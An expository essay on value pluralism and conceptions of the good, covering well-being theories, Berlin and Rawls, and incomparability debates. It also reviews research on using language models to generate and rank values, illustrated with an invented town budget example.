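# Value pluralism in AI: generating and ranking rival conceptions of the good

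## What a conception of the good is, and what value pluralism claims

People disagree about what makes a human life go well. Some put accomplishment first, others the company of family and neighbours, and most live by a mixture they have never written down. Philosophers call a connected set of views on this question a conception of the good. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. If it is true, more than one conception of the good may be correct, and a person who follows one may give up something valuable that another conception would have kept.

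AI gives this ancient dispute a practical side. A system that advises people about their careers, or helps a council divide a budget, needs some standard of what is good for the people it affects, and somebody has to choose that standard. How could a process that uses AI produce and rank rival accounts of flourishing (a human life going well as a whole), and what would the ranking mean? Can those accounts compete without harm to anyone's basic needs? Do AI systems built around several values do better than those built around one objective? The answers depend on what such accounts are and what pluralists claim about them.

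### What counts as a conception of the good

A conception of the good is a connected view of what makes a human life go well, which can guide choices and rule some out. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin describes a close equivalent in *Two Concepts of Liberty* when he writes that a society that decides to make children go to school relies on a vision, conscious or not, of "what constitutes a fulfilled human life".

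The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses the offer of a job that pays well but is many miles from one's friends and family to show that people weigh one part of a good life against another. Someone might prefer to stay, but a preference ranks two options and need not carry any reason that would help with the next choice. "Own a house by forty" is a goal, which a person can reach and then have to replace, and it does not explain why a house is worth the years spent on it. "Never break a promise to an employer" is a rule that people with very different ideas of a good life can keep. "Live life to the full" is a slogan that fits taking the job and refusing it equally well.

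A conception of the good guides more than a single choice. Someone who believes that a good life depends chiefly on lasting ties to other people has reason to refuse the job, join the local choir, and distrust any goal that would leave no time for those ties.

A conception of the good is a view about what makes a life good *for* the person living it, which differs from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, giving to charity may be morally good, but whether it improves the giver's life is an open question. A view about the good life also doesn't settle who may impose it. For example, a person can believe that only a life of learning is worth much and that no government should push anybody towards one.

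### Four families of account

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. They often class a fourth family, which holds that the good lies in exercising human capacities, as a type of objective list theory, but its reasoning is distinct enough to treat separately.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. The standard hard case for hedonism is Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), which describes a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in the tank. Nozick thinks people would refuse to plug in for life, and gives three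 reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone long in the tank is brave or kind. And the machine limits us to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper.

The hedonists' best reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it, because they cannot lose themselves in a book or a game. People who believe that such activities matter in themselves therefore get more pleasure, and by hedonism's own standard, they are better off holding that belief. If so, people would recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true, and their recoil is weaker evidence against hedonism than it first appears. But the reply does not give anyone a positive reason to plug in, and the argument remains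 unresolved.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They can easily explain the refusal, because the would-be novelist wants to write a novel and would not write one in the tank. Economists also found the approach convenient, since choices reveal desires, whereas pleasure is private and hard to measure.

Desire theorists must say which desires count. One answer is that every satisfied desire adds to a person's well-being. Against this, Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. Taking it would satisfy thousands of desires, yet there seems to be no reason to start. The theorist can respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But an orphan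 raised in a monastery might choose to remain a monk because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like, and his life might well go better outside. The theorist can then count only the desires a person would have with full information. In a famous example from John Rawls, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who is fully informed about her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. The theory implies that this is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept that result. Others conclude that desire theorists reverse the order of explanation, because people want to write great novels only when they already think it a good thing to do.

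Objective list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Critics call the theory élitist because it implies that learning improves the life of a man who neither enjoys knowledge nor wants it. Some respond with a hybrid theory, on which knowledge is good for him only if he also enjoys or wants it. Others accept the charge but reply that an élitist theory can still be true. Objective list theorists have only reflective judgement to decide what goes on the list, but hedonists and desire theorists have no better basis for their own theories.

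The fourth family goes back to Aristotle, who argued that the good of any being lies in its characteristic activity, which for human beings is reasoning. A good human life therefore consists in reasoning well and in accordance with the virtues. Modern perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka have developed the idea that things are good for people because they perfect human nature. But someone of excellent judgement who has lost every friend and comfort through his honesty may be a fine example of a human being without doing what is best for himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that Aristotle's argument appears to confuse being a good human being with doing what is best for oneself, though it finds some independent support for his conclusion in his portraits of virtuous and vicious lives.

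Each of these theories is an account of which things make a life go well and why they do. A hedonist and a desire theorist might recommend the same pleasant experiences and still disagree about what makes them good. An everyday conception of the good, such as one centred on friendship, can therefore belong to more than one family. A hedonist can defend it by arguing that company is pleasant, and a list theorist by arguing that friendship is good in itself. Anyone who collects or ranks conceptions has to decide whether two views with the same advice but different reasons count as one entry or two.

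### What value pluralism claims

Berlin sets out his pluralism at the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Ordinary experience, he writes, presents people with "choices between ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", where realising some means sacrificing others. Justice can conflict with generosity, for example, and loyalty to one's friends with loyalty to the public. In his view better people or clearer thinking would not remove these conflicts, which would persist even in an ideal world of wholly good and rational men. He also denies that all values lie on one scale. If they did, he says, a slide rule could in principle make our moral decisions for us. (Values with no common unit of measurement are *incommensurable*, although it may still be possible to compare the options that realise them.)

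In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, a section of his last essay, Berlin (1998) also claims that the number of human values is finite, whatever that number is, and that these values are objective because pursuing them is part of being human. A pluralist need not accept Berlin's version of objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) entry treats pluralism as independent of any particular theory about the status of moral claims.

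Isaiah Berlin's statements of pluralism contain many ambiguities, according to the *Isaiah Berlin* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and later philosophers have tried to clear them up. The most useful clarification concerns the level at which values are plural. Almost everyone agrees that many things are valuable. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore agreed, but thought that all good things share a single property, goodness, in different amounts. Tucker's *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* calls the view that many things are valuable "weak pluralism" and the view that there are many values or kinds of value "strong pluralism". Pluralists and monists disagree about strong pluralism. The philosopher Blum finds that defenders of pluralism word it differently but share the thesis that there is a plurality of values at the most fundamental level.

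A theory's wording can obscure whether it is monist or pluralist. "Well-being" is a singular noun, but it may refer to a group of things such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. Someone who says that well-being is the only value may therefore be a pluralist.

One argument for strong pluralism starts from regret. A person can make the right choice and still reasonably regret the option they turned down. This makes sense if the rejected option was good in a different way, but it would be odd if that option offered only a smaller amount of what the person got anyway. The argument has some force, but a monist can answer that people regret losing a particular thing, such as a friendship, even when it was good for the same underlying reason as the career they chose instead. Monism is also simpler, and pluralists have to explain how people compare values that have nothing in common.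 But monists who try to match the complexity of real choices tend to make their one value so complex that it starts to look like several.

Value pluralism is a claim about values, while a conception of the good is a whole view that arranges them. Pluralism about values doesn't by itself imply that more than one conception is sound. If achievement and fellowship are both basic values, and no single life has room for both in full, then a life arranged around achievement may be as sound as one arranged around fellowship. But a pluralist could consistently hold that one particular mixture is best for everybody, and doesn't have to accept every conception that someone proposes.

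### Monism, relativism and disagreement

Value monism is the view that all value reduces to one basic value. A hedonist who thinks friendship and knowledge matter only for the pleasure they bring is a monist. According to Blum, monism dominated most of the history of philosophy, but only a few contemporary authors defend it.

Berlin uses "monism" more broadly, for the belief that all genuine truths must fit into a single harmony. He blames this belief for despotism, since those who think they know the one answer will feel entitled to command everybody else. But monism could have bad effects and still be true. It also need not lead to despotism, since a hedonist may well think that people find the most pleasure when nobody directs them. Whether pluralism leads to tolerance is also disputed. Berlin thought that liberal consequences follow from it, and the political theorist William Galston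 developed the argument at length. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* replies directly to Galston and argues for the conclusion stated in its title.

Pluralism also differs from relativism, which holds that each person's values are their own and that when two people's values clash, neither can claim to be right. Berlin rejected this view. He did not think a preference for concentration camps was on a par with a taste for milk in coffee. He held that the plural values are real, and that a person with enough imagination can see why someone else would pursue a value that they do not pursue themselves.

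A conception of the good can be humanly intelligible and still thoroughly bad, so passing this last test does not show that it is sound. Berlin says that he can understand how people fed enough false belief could come to see Nazi values as their only salvation. He still calls those people "wickedly wrong", and says that others must fight them, by war if necessary.

Pluralism is a claim about value, which makes it different from the observation that people disagree. People disagree about plenty of questions that have one right answer. *Varieties of ethical pluralism* (Josh C, 2006) describes a position on which pluralism is true and yet everyone might come to agree that one way of life is best. Their agreement would be a consensus rather than a discovery of the truth about value. A survey of opinion, however large, therefore cannot by itself decide between pluralism and monism.

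### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, claims in *Public Reason Revisited* that free institutions normally produce a variety of conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. He calls this the fact of reasonable pluralism, and readers easily confuse it with Berlin's claim. The disagreement Rawls has in mind persists among people who reason well and in good faith.

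Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, traces reasonable disagreement about the good to what he calls the burdens of judgment. People have to balance different kinds of evidence and values, and careful people do so differently. His idea of a reasonable person is also partly moral, because reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to them if others do, and think it wrong to use political power to repress reasonable doctrines they do not share.

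None of this requires value pluralism. Suppose hedonism is correct and pleasure is the only basic value. A thoughtful person who reflects on cases like the experience machine could still conclude that knowledge is good even when it brings no pleasure. She would be mistaken, but she would have used the same kind of reflective judgement that hedonists rely on, without being careless or dishonest. Even two convinced hedonists might disagree about whether a scholar's life or a farmer's contains more pleasure, because the evidence is hard to weigh. In a free society nobody can force these people to agree, so their disagreement will last even though there is only one basic value and some of them are wrong about it. Rawls allows for this when he says that people affirm many reasonable doctrines, "not all of which can be true or right".

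Conversely, value pluralism could be true even where hardly anyone disagreed, such as in a country whose rulers had stamped out every way of life but one.

A public body thus has two separate reasons to consider several conceptions of the good. Pluralists argue that several may be correct, so a ranking that puts one first may misdescribe the values themselves. Rawls's reason is that even if only one is correct, reasonable citizens will not agree on which, so the body would not be entitled to enforce such a ranking even if it were accurate.

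### A town that must choose one plan

An invented town has enough money for one spending plan. It could build institutes for research and skilled training, put on public festivals, open retreats in the nearby countryside, or divide the money in a mixed plan. Its residents hold three conceptions of the good. On the achievement account, a life goes well through difficult work done well. On the fellowship account, it goes well through close ties and shared occasions. On the contemplation account, it goes well through quiet attention, whether in prayer, in study or in the open air.

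The choice also affects how many hours of home care a disabled resident gets, because the plans leave the town with different amounts of money and staff to provide it. The resident needs five hours a week. All the figures below are invented.

| Plan | Achievement account (0–10) | Fellowship account (0–10) | Contemplation account (0–10) | Weekly hours of care received (5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
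| Institutes | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Festivals | 5 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Retreats | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed plan | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Each score measures how well a plan does by the standards of one account. Each account has its own scale, so a 10 for achievement is not necessarily worth as much as a 10 for fellowship. The last column measures a basic need, something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever else they want.

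## How an AI process can produce rival accounts of flourishing

The invented town started with three accounts of a good life, but a real council would have to obtain its own. It has four main options: take them from existing traditions and texts, interview residents, ask a language model to list the values at stake, or have a philosopher work with a model to build a new theory.

Whichever it chooses, the results should pass four tests, although an account that passes them can still be wrong. Each account should be coherent, so that it does not give opposite advice about the same choice without a way to resolve the conflict. People who hold the view should recognise it as theirs. Each account should also give guidance, which in the town means favouring some of the four plans over others. Finally, the set should not consist of many versions of one view, as it might if "fellowship", "community"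 and "belonging" were separate entries.

### Texts and interviews

An AI process can most easily draw rival accounts of flourishing from existing traditions. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering language models towards chosen values, describes several catalogues that a process could start from. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, and arranged them along two contrasts, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven duties, including fidelity, gratitude and self-improvement, each of which binds us unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Karel Vasak sorted human rights into three generations, which are civil liberties, social and economic rights, and collective rights such as self-determination.

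Scholars have argued over these catalogues for decades, so their contents are fairly clear, but none of them is a conception of the good. Schwartz's list covers what people care about but not how a life should combine those things, and most of Ross's duties concern what we owe to other people. Somebody would still have to turn the items into a connected view. Texts also overrepresent the views of the kinds of people who write them, so a council that relied on published philosophy could easily miss a view that many residents hold but nobody has written down.

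An interviewer, human or AI, can ask residents what they attend to when they make a choice, and record the answers on values cards. A model can also draft statements that a divided group might endorse. The residents can then correct the wording, which is the most direct way to find out whether they recognise the view as their own.

### Value Kaleidoscope

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large-scale attempt to have a language model supply the values. It introduced a dataset, ValuePrism, and a model, Kaleido. The researchers started with 1.3 million short descriptions of situations that users had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgement. They removed ill-formed and irrelevant entries, and most of the toxic and sexual ones, which left 31,000.

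Prompted with each situation, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, named the relevant values, rights and duties, explained each one, and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it, or depending on the context. For example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it. This produced 218,000 items, or about seven per situation: 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties. Many items recur, and only 4,200 of the values are distinct.

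The researchers then trained Kaleido, a much smaller open model, on this data. Given a situation and a value, Kaleido produces a relevance score, the probability it assigns to "relevant" rather than "irrelevant". It also produces probabilities that the value supports the action, opposes it or could go either way. To build a list for a new situation, the full system generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates. For "biking to work instead of driving", it counts "be environmentally responsible" and "contribute to a cleaner environment" as near-duplicates.

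Kaleido's relevance score estimates whether GPT-4 would have mentioned a value, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, because the relevant examples in training were items that GPT-4 had listed for a situation and the irrelevant ones came from other situations. They asked 18 people to judge each of 700 items, and the share who found an item relevant correlated with Kaleido's scores at only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model.

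People were more positive about the items themselves. Crowdworkers reviewed a tenth of ValuePrism, and all three reviewers rated 91% of the items good. They agreed unanimously with 87% of the labels for support and opposition. When asked to add anything missing, they made suggestions only 0.35% of the time. That is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because noticing what is missing takes more effort than approving what is there. In a separate study, 613 people from varied social backgrounds assessed items for 100 situations, and the researchers found no significant differences between groups. All 613 were in the United States, however, so the study cannot show how people elsewhere would judge the lists.

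A system that looks for values on both sides may invent a bad reason for one side. To test this, the researchers gave Kaleido 10 plainly bad and 10 plainly good actions that they had written. It produced nothing in favour of the bad actions and nothing against the good ones, though 20 cases is a small sample.

Kaleido can also turn its list into a verdict on an action. It multiplies each value's relevance by its support or opposition and adds up the results:

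V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

Here *a* is the action, *v* is each value, right or duty on the list, R is its relevance, and the V on the right is how far it supports or opposes the action. Users can inspect every term and give any value a weight of zero. But the sum puts all the values on a single scale, which Berlin said could not be done. The spread among the values may be more useful than their sum. When some values supported the action and others opposed it, researchers were more likely to have classed the dilemma as ambiguous, and a simple cut-off separated ambiguous from clear cases with 81% accuracy.

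Even a perfect list of this kind would give the town only separate values, not an account of the good life. Asked about building research institutes, Kaleido might return "knowledge" and "community", but not the view that a life goes well chiefly through one of them. The crowdworkers' approval does not settle recognition either, because a person can agree that honesty matters to a decision without holding any account of the good life in which honesty is central.

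Later researchers have mostly reused the data or narrowed the question. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses ValuePrism to test models on subjective judgements, and extends it with labels for Schwartz's ten values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) prompts a model to name the "single most dominant core value" behind each option in an everyday dilemma, in one to four words. The answers are easy to count, but this format records only one motive for someone who turns down a distant job out of both love and caution.

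Newer models list considerations well when asked, as Zhu and Lazar found in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). They used 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models had covered 68% to 72% of those points in free-form answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write their own checklists, coverage rose to 84% to 89%. Across 11 models, points found only in the models' checklists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. That ratio calls for some caution, because GPT-5.4 helped judge which points were unique and its own checklists had the highest ratio, at 4.44. But even a model with 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points. Listing what matters now seems easier for models than connecting it into a view.

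### Building a new theory with a model's help

A philosopher can also use AI to construct a theory that nobody yet holds. William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, did this in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney. He credits "extensive back and forth" with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for part of its development, but does not say what the models contributed.

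The theory takes as given how well each life or experience goes and ranks whole populations, so it is not itself a conception of the good. MacAskill compares two worlds. In one, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. In the other, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in the first. He thinks the varied world is better, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Raising everybody in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would improve it and produce exactly the same levels of welfare as in the world of copies. If only those levels matter, the world of copies must be better than the original varied world.

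To avoid this, MacAskill pictures all possible types of experience as points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area around it, but extra light makes less difference where the wheel is already bright. In a simplified version with nine areas, an area that receives an amount of light *x* adds *x*/(*x* + 1) to the value of the world. Three units of light add 0.75 if they all fall in one area, but 1.5 (0.5 per area) if they are spread evenly over three. A varied world can approach a value of 9, while a world of copies can light at most six areas, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains.

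The theory also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of excellent lives there is a better one made up of an enormous number of lives barely worth living. It avoids this because MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the wheel. He defends the assumption partly by arguing that the wheel is meant to capture our considered judgements, including the judgement that the conclusion is repugnant. He also argues independently that some experiences, such as creative insight, do not come in barely good forms. He says the theory's biggest problem is suffering, because if bad experiences saturate too, adding more suffering to a world that already has an enormous amount hardly counts.

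*Optimization and its Discontents*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists with philosophical interests, objects to the whole method. It uses John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living" to argue that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways. It adds the philosopher of science Karl Popper's argument that nobody can know in advance what people will later learn. Anyone who ranks possible futures must therefore make assumptions about what their inhabitants will come to value. A theorist who draws the map and adjusts it to fit his own intuitions will get the results he wants. The essay counts the three AI systems among the collaborators whose intuitions shaped the theory, which goes further than MacAskill's acknowledgement.

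MacAskill has not replied to this essay directly. His draft considers the idea that variety is only a means to other goods, but the world of copies still seems worse to him after he allows for that. He points out that most people would not choose to relive their best moment for ever, even if they could never get bored. In a follow-up post responding to readers of *The Saturation View*, he addresses other objections, including that moving from the copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. *The reified referent* likewise denies that a change can improve the world if no individual gains from it. MacAskill replies that this principle would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people's welfare. He accepts that his theory will not persuade readers who do not share his starting intuition.

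Popper's argument works better against forecasts than against rankings, since a person can judge that one described future is better than another without predicting either. But it does count against treating the map as finished, because people may discover kinds of experience that aren't on it. The complaint about intuitions applies to every theory of well-being, but it matters a great deal for a process meant to produce rival theories. A model that helps MacAskill fit a theory to his judgements could just as well help someone who prefers the world of copies fit a theory to theirs. To get rival theories this way, a council would have to start with people who disagree.

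### How alike different models are

A council may not get much disagreement simply by putting the same question to several models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries. It converted the answers into numerical vectors that represent meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

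Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, far below these figures, but Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains even by this comparison.

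Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. It is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same requests. Asking for something less obvious helped a little. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

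When models produce accounts of flourishing, similarity in their values matters more than similarity in their metaphors. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed one of Schwartz's ten values. They gave the questions to five American and five Chinese models and calculated how often each model chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs among 47 people. Part of this gap is statistical, because each person answered only about 110 questions, which makes their profiles noisier. But the gap is very large, and the models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average human profile. A council that consulted all ten models this way would get roughly the average person's priorities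 from each of them.

Other methods find more variety. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a survey from moral psychology and found that models differ from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that these differences grow as models become more capable. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' moral judgements also shift with the language of the question, in ways that only partly match the cultures concerned. Asking in Hindi or Spanish may therefore produce a different account, but not necessarily one that Hindi or Spanish speakers would recognise.

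A council that wants accounts of flourishing that really differ should start from a varied set of people and texts, and use models to draft and organise the results. It should count accounts as distinct only if their ideas differ, not just their wording. One way to check is to apply each account to the same set of choices and compare both the resulting advice and the reasons for it.

### Who chose the categories

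An AI system can produce varied answers to a question that nobody was able to challenge. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that work on pluralism in AI has concentrated on the variety of outputs and neglected who decides the categories. Mushkani calls the resulting failure ontological flattening, which happens when four conditions hold together: a concept is contested or depends on its context, the system fixes it as a narrow category or measure, disagreement about it disappears from view, and the people affected have no real power to revise it. Mushkani accepts simplification if its makers document it, record dissent and let people reopen the decision.

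Mushkani's examples come from projects on public space. In one, 30 community organisations took part over two years. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort and safety. Participants then compared pairs of images, and majority voting turned their judgements on several criteria into simple preferences for training an image model. People favoured the trained model's images over the original's more often than not, but they also gave many neutral answers. A neutral answer might mean that two designs were good in different ways, and that information is lost when people can only say which image is better. In another project, a model was trained to rate how inclusive streets were from photographs. Its ratings could drift towards measuring how attractive a street looked, whereas participants associated inclusivity with acceptance and belonging,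 which a photograph barely shows.

These cases make the problem plausible, but they come from Mushkani's own related projects and do not show that giving people power over categories leads to better outcomes. Residents who helped choose the criteria could still choose badly. Still, the argument points to a gap in the usual checks. The people who reviewed ValuePrism could reject an item or suggest a missing one, but they had no say in the researchers' decision to sort everything into values, rights and duties. Someone who thinks about a good life mainly in terms of character, or of loyalty to a particular place, would have to translate that view into those terms before it could be included.

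The town's table can go wrong in the same way. The institutes plan scores 10 on the achievement account, which values difficult work done well. Suppose a home-care worker objects that looking after a disabled resident is difficult work and she does it well, yet the plan that scores highest for achievement leaves the resident without enough care. Whoever scored the plans took "achievement" to mean research and skilled training. Asking ten more models to score the plans would not reveal the problem if every prompt used the same definition.

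Two of Mushkani's conditions clearly hold here, because people dispute what counts as achievement and the table fixes one meaning of it. Whether the other two hold depends on what the council does next. If it publishes only the score of 10 and gives the care worker no way to challenge it, the table flattens her view. If it records her objection beside the score and lets residents propose a revised account, the score is a provisional simplification. The council would then have to decide whether her view is a fourth conception of the good or a better version of the achievement account. Her reasons are the same as that account's, which suggests a better version, but her advice about the institutes is nearly the opposite of what it recommends.

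## Whether rival accounts can be ranked at all

When the council asks whether the care worker has a better version of the achievement account, it is ranking one conception of the good above another. People often compare things that have no common unit, which weakens the objection that pluralism rules out such rankings because values that do not reduce to one another may have no common unit. Even where comparison fails, a council can still reject some options.

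### Comparing without a common unit

Values are incommensurable when they lack a common unit, whereas options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them. Some philosophers use the two words interchangeably, which makes it easy to assume that options are incomparable because the values involved are incommensurable.

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) traces the idea of incommensurability to the Pythagoreans, who found that no unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square in whole numbers. The diagonal is still obviously longer. Mathematicians have since measured both lengths with real numbers, but pluralists doubt that any such scale exists for values. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) gives an example closer to the town's problem, comparing Mozart with Talentlessi, an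 invented and very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative, even if no unit measures creativity in both music and sculpture. Similarly, an institute that teaches hundreds of people a trade is better than one dull street party, even if achievement and fellowship share no unit.

Without a common unit, however, the council cannot rank the plans by adding up their scores. The mixed plan's three scores total 18, and each of the other plans totals 15. But each account has its own scale, so the council could just as well double every achievement score. The institutes plan would then lead the mixed plan by 25 to 24, even though neither plan had changed.

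### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equal starts with a choice of career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry takes its example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between success as a lawyer and success as a clarinettist. The argument runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
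2. A slightly improved legal career, with higher pay for example, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.

The last three premises imply that the original careers are not equally good. Together with the first premise, this means that none of the three familiar relations holds between them.

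The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because one career may be better even if nobody can tell which. Chang replies with the example of someone who tastes coffee and tea. The drinker may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what the drinker could be missing about how the drinks taste to them. This is convincing for tastes, but people have no such authority over which career is better. For those cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its judgement, though it could still be wrong.

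Chang also gives a version that does not rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Suppose that adding a dollar to a career's salary can never turn it from worse than a very different career into better. With enough money the first career would be better than the second, and with little enough it would be worse, so at some salary in between it must be neither. The two cannot be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the first career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then separate worse from better, which contradicts the starting assumption. But someone who believes in an exact but hidden ranking will reject that assumption, because on their view some dollar does make the difference.

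### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable, but his argument rules out only "better", "worse" and "equally good". To reach his conclusion, he must also assume that no other positive relation could hold between them.

Chang rejects that assumption and argues for a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, and that neither is more creative than the other. Suppose also that a long line of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart must therefore be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.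 Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they must be on a par. This is the most serious objection to Raz's reading, because he has to say that some tiny loss of skill makes one sculptor in the line comparable with Mozart when the sculptor before him was not.

But the same reasoning can prove that one grain of sand is a heap, if removing a grain never turns a heap into something else. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable" in the same way. Chang had anticipated this objection and suggested that comparability, unlike baldness, does not come in degrees, although she was not sure that this settled the matter. Elson replies that her defence answers only one of two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. If he is right, parity may still exist, but a central argument for it fails.

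Chang's principle applies only where people can balance a loss in one respect against a gain in another. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so a change counts as an improvement only if it helps someone and harms nobody. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one situation, and 9 and 10 in another, the situations are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second situation to 10 makes it better than the first, so here a small change does make incomparable situations comparable. The town's plans may therefore be on a par if residents can weigh lost fellowship against gained achievement, but if they cannot, Raz's description fits better.

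The philosopher John Broome defends a third reading in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He thinks "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. The word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. One career is better than the other on some of them and worse on others, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse. This view is attractive partly because it explains why the case for an option grows gradually as the option improves, even before it becomes definitely better.

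Broome once supported his view with the collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who likes to holiday in large countries and does not otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without it.

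In the same collection, Chang makes what seems the strongest objection to Broome. People can settle whether a borderline man is bald by deciding where to draw the line. But someone who arbitrarily declares investment banking a better career than interior design has not settled which is better. Defenders of vagueness might say that the question seems open only because so much is at stake. Chang answers with the example of a teacher who must judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, yet picking one at random does not settle it. She insists that her point is about the question itself, not anyone's feelings. Still, the main evidence that the question remains open is that it seems open to us, and a defender of vagueness can try to explain that impression away.

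Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, challenge both Raz and Chang. They argue that every comparative in natural language follows one rule: if two things can stand in the comparison at all, at least one of them is at least as good, as tall or as red as the other. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer those of their arguments that rest on the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Broome's view is compatible with the rule, since the rule may hold even when it is vague which of the two things ranks higher.

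The council can learn from this dispute without resolving it. If the institutes and festivals plans are a case of this kind, all three readings imply that neither plan is definitely better and that the two are not definitely equal. An AI tool that must rank the four plans from first to fourth, or declare a tie, would then misreport how these two compare, whichever reading is correct.

### What a partial ranking still permits

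A partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked. The council can build one from the town's table by ranking one plan above another if the first does at least as well on every account and better on at least one. The council then only has to order the plans within each account, without deciding how much fellowship a given amount of achievement is worth.

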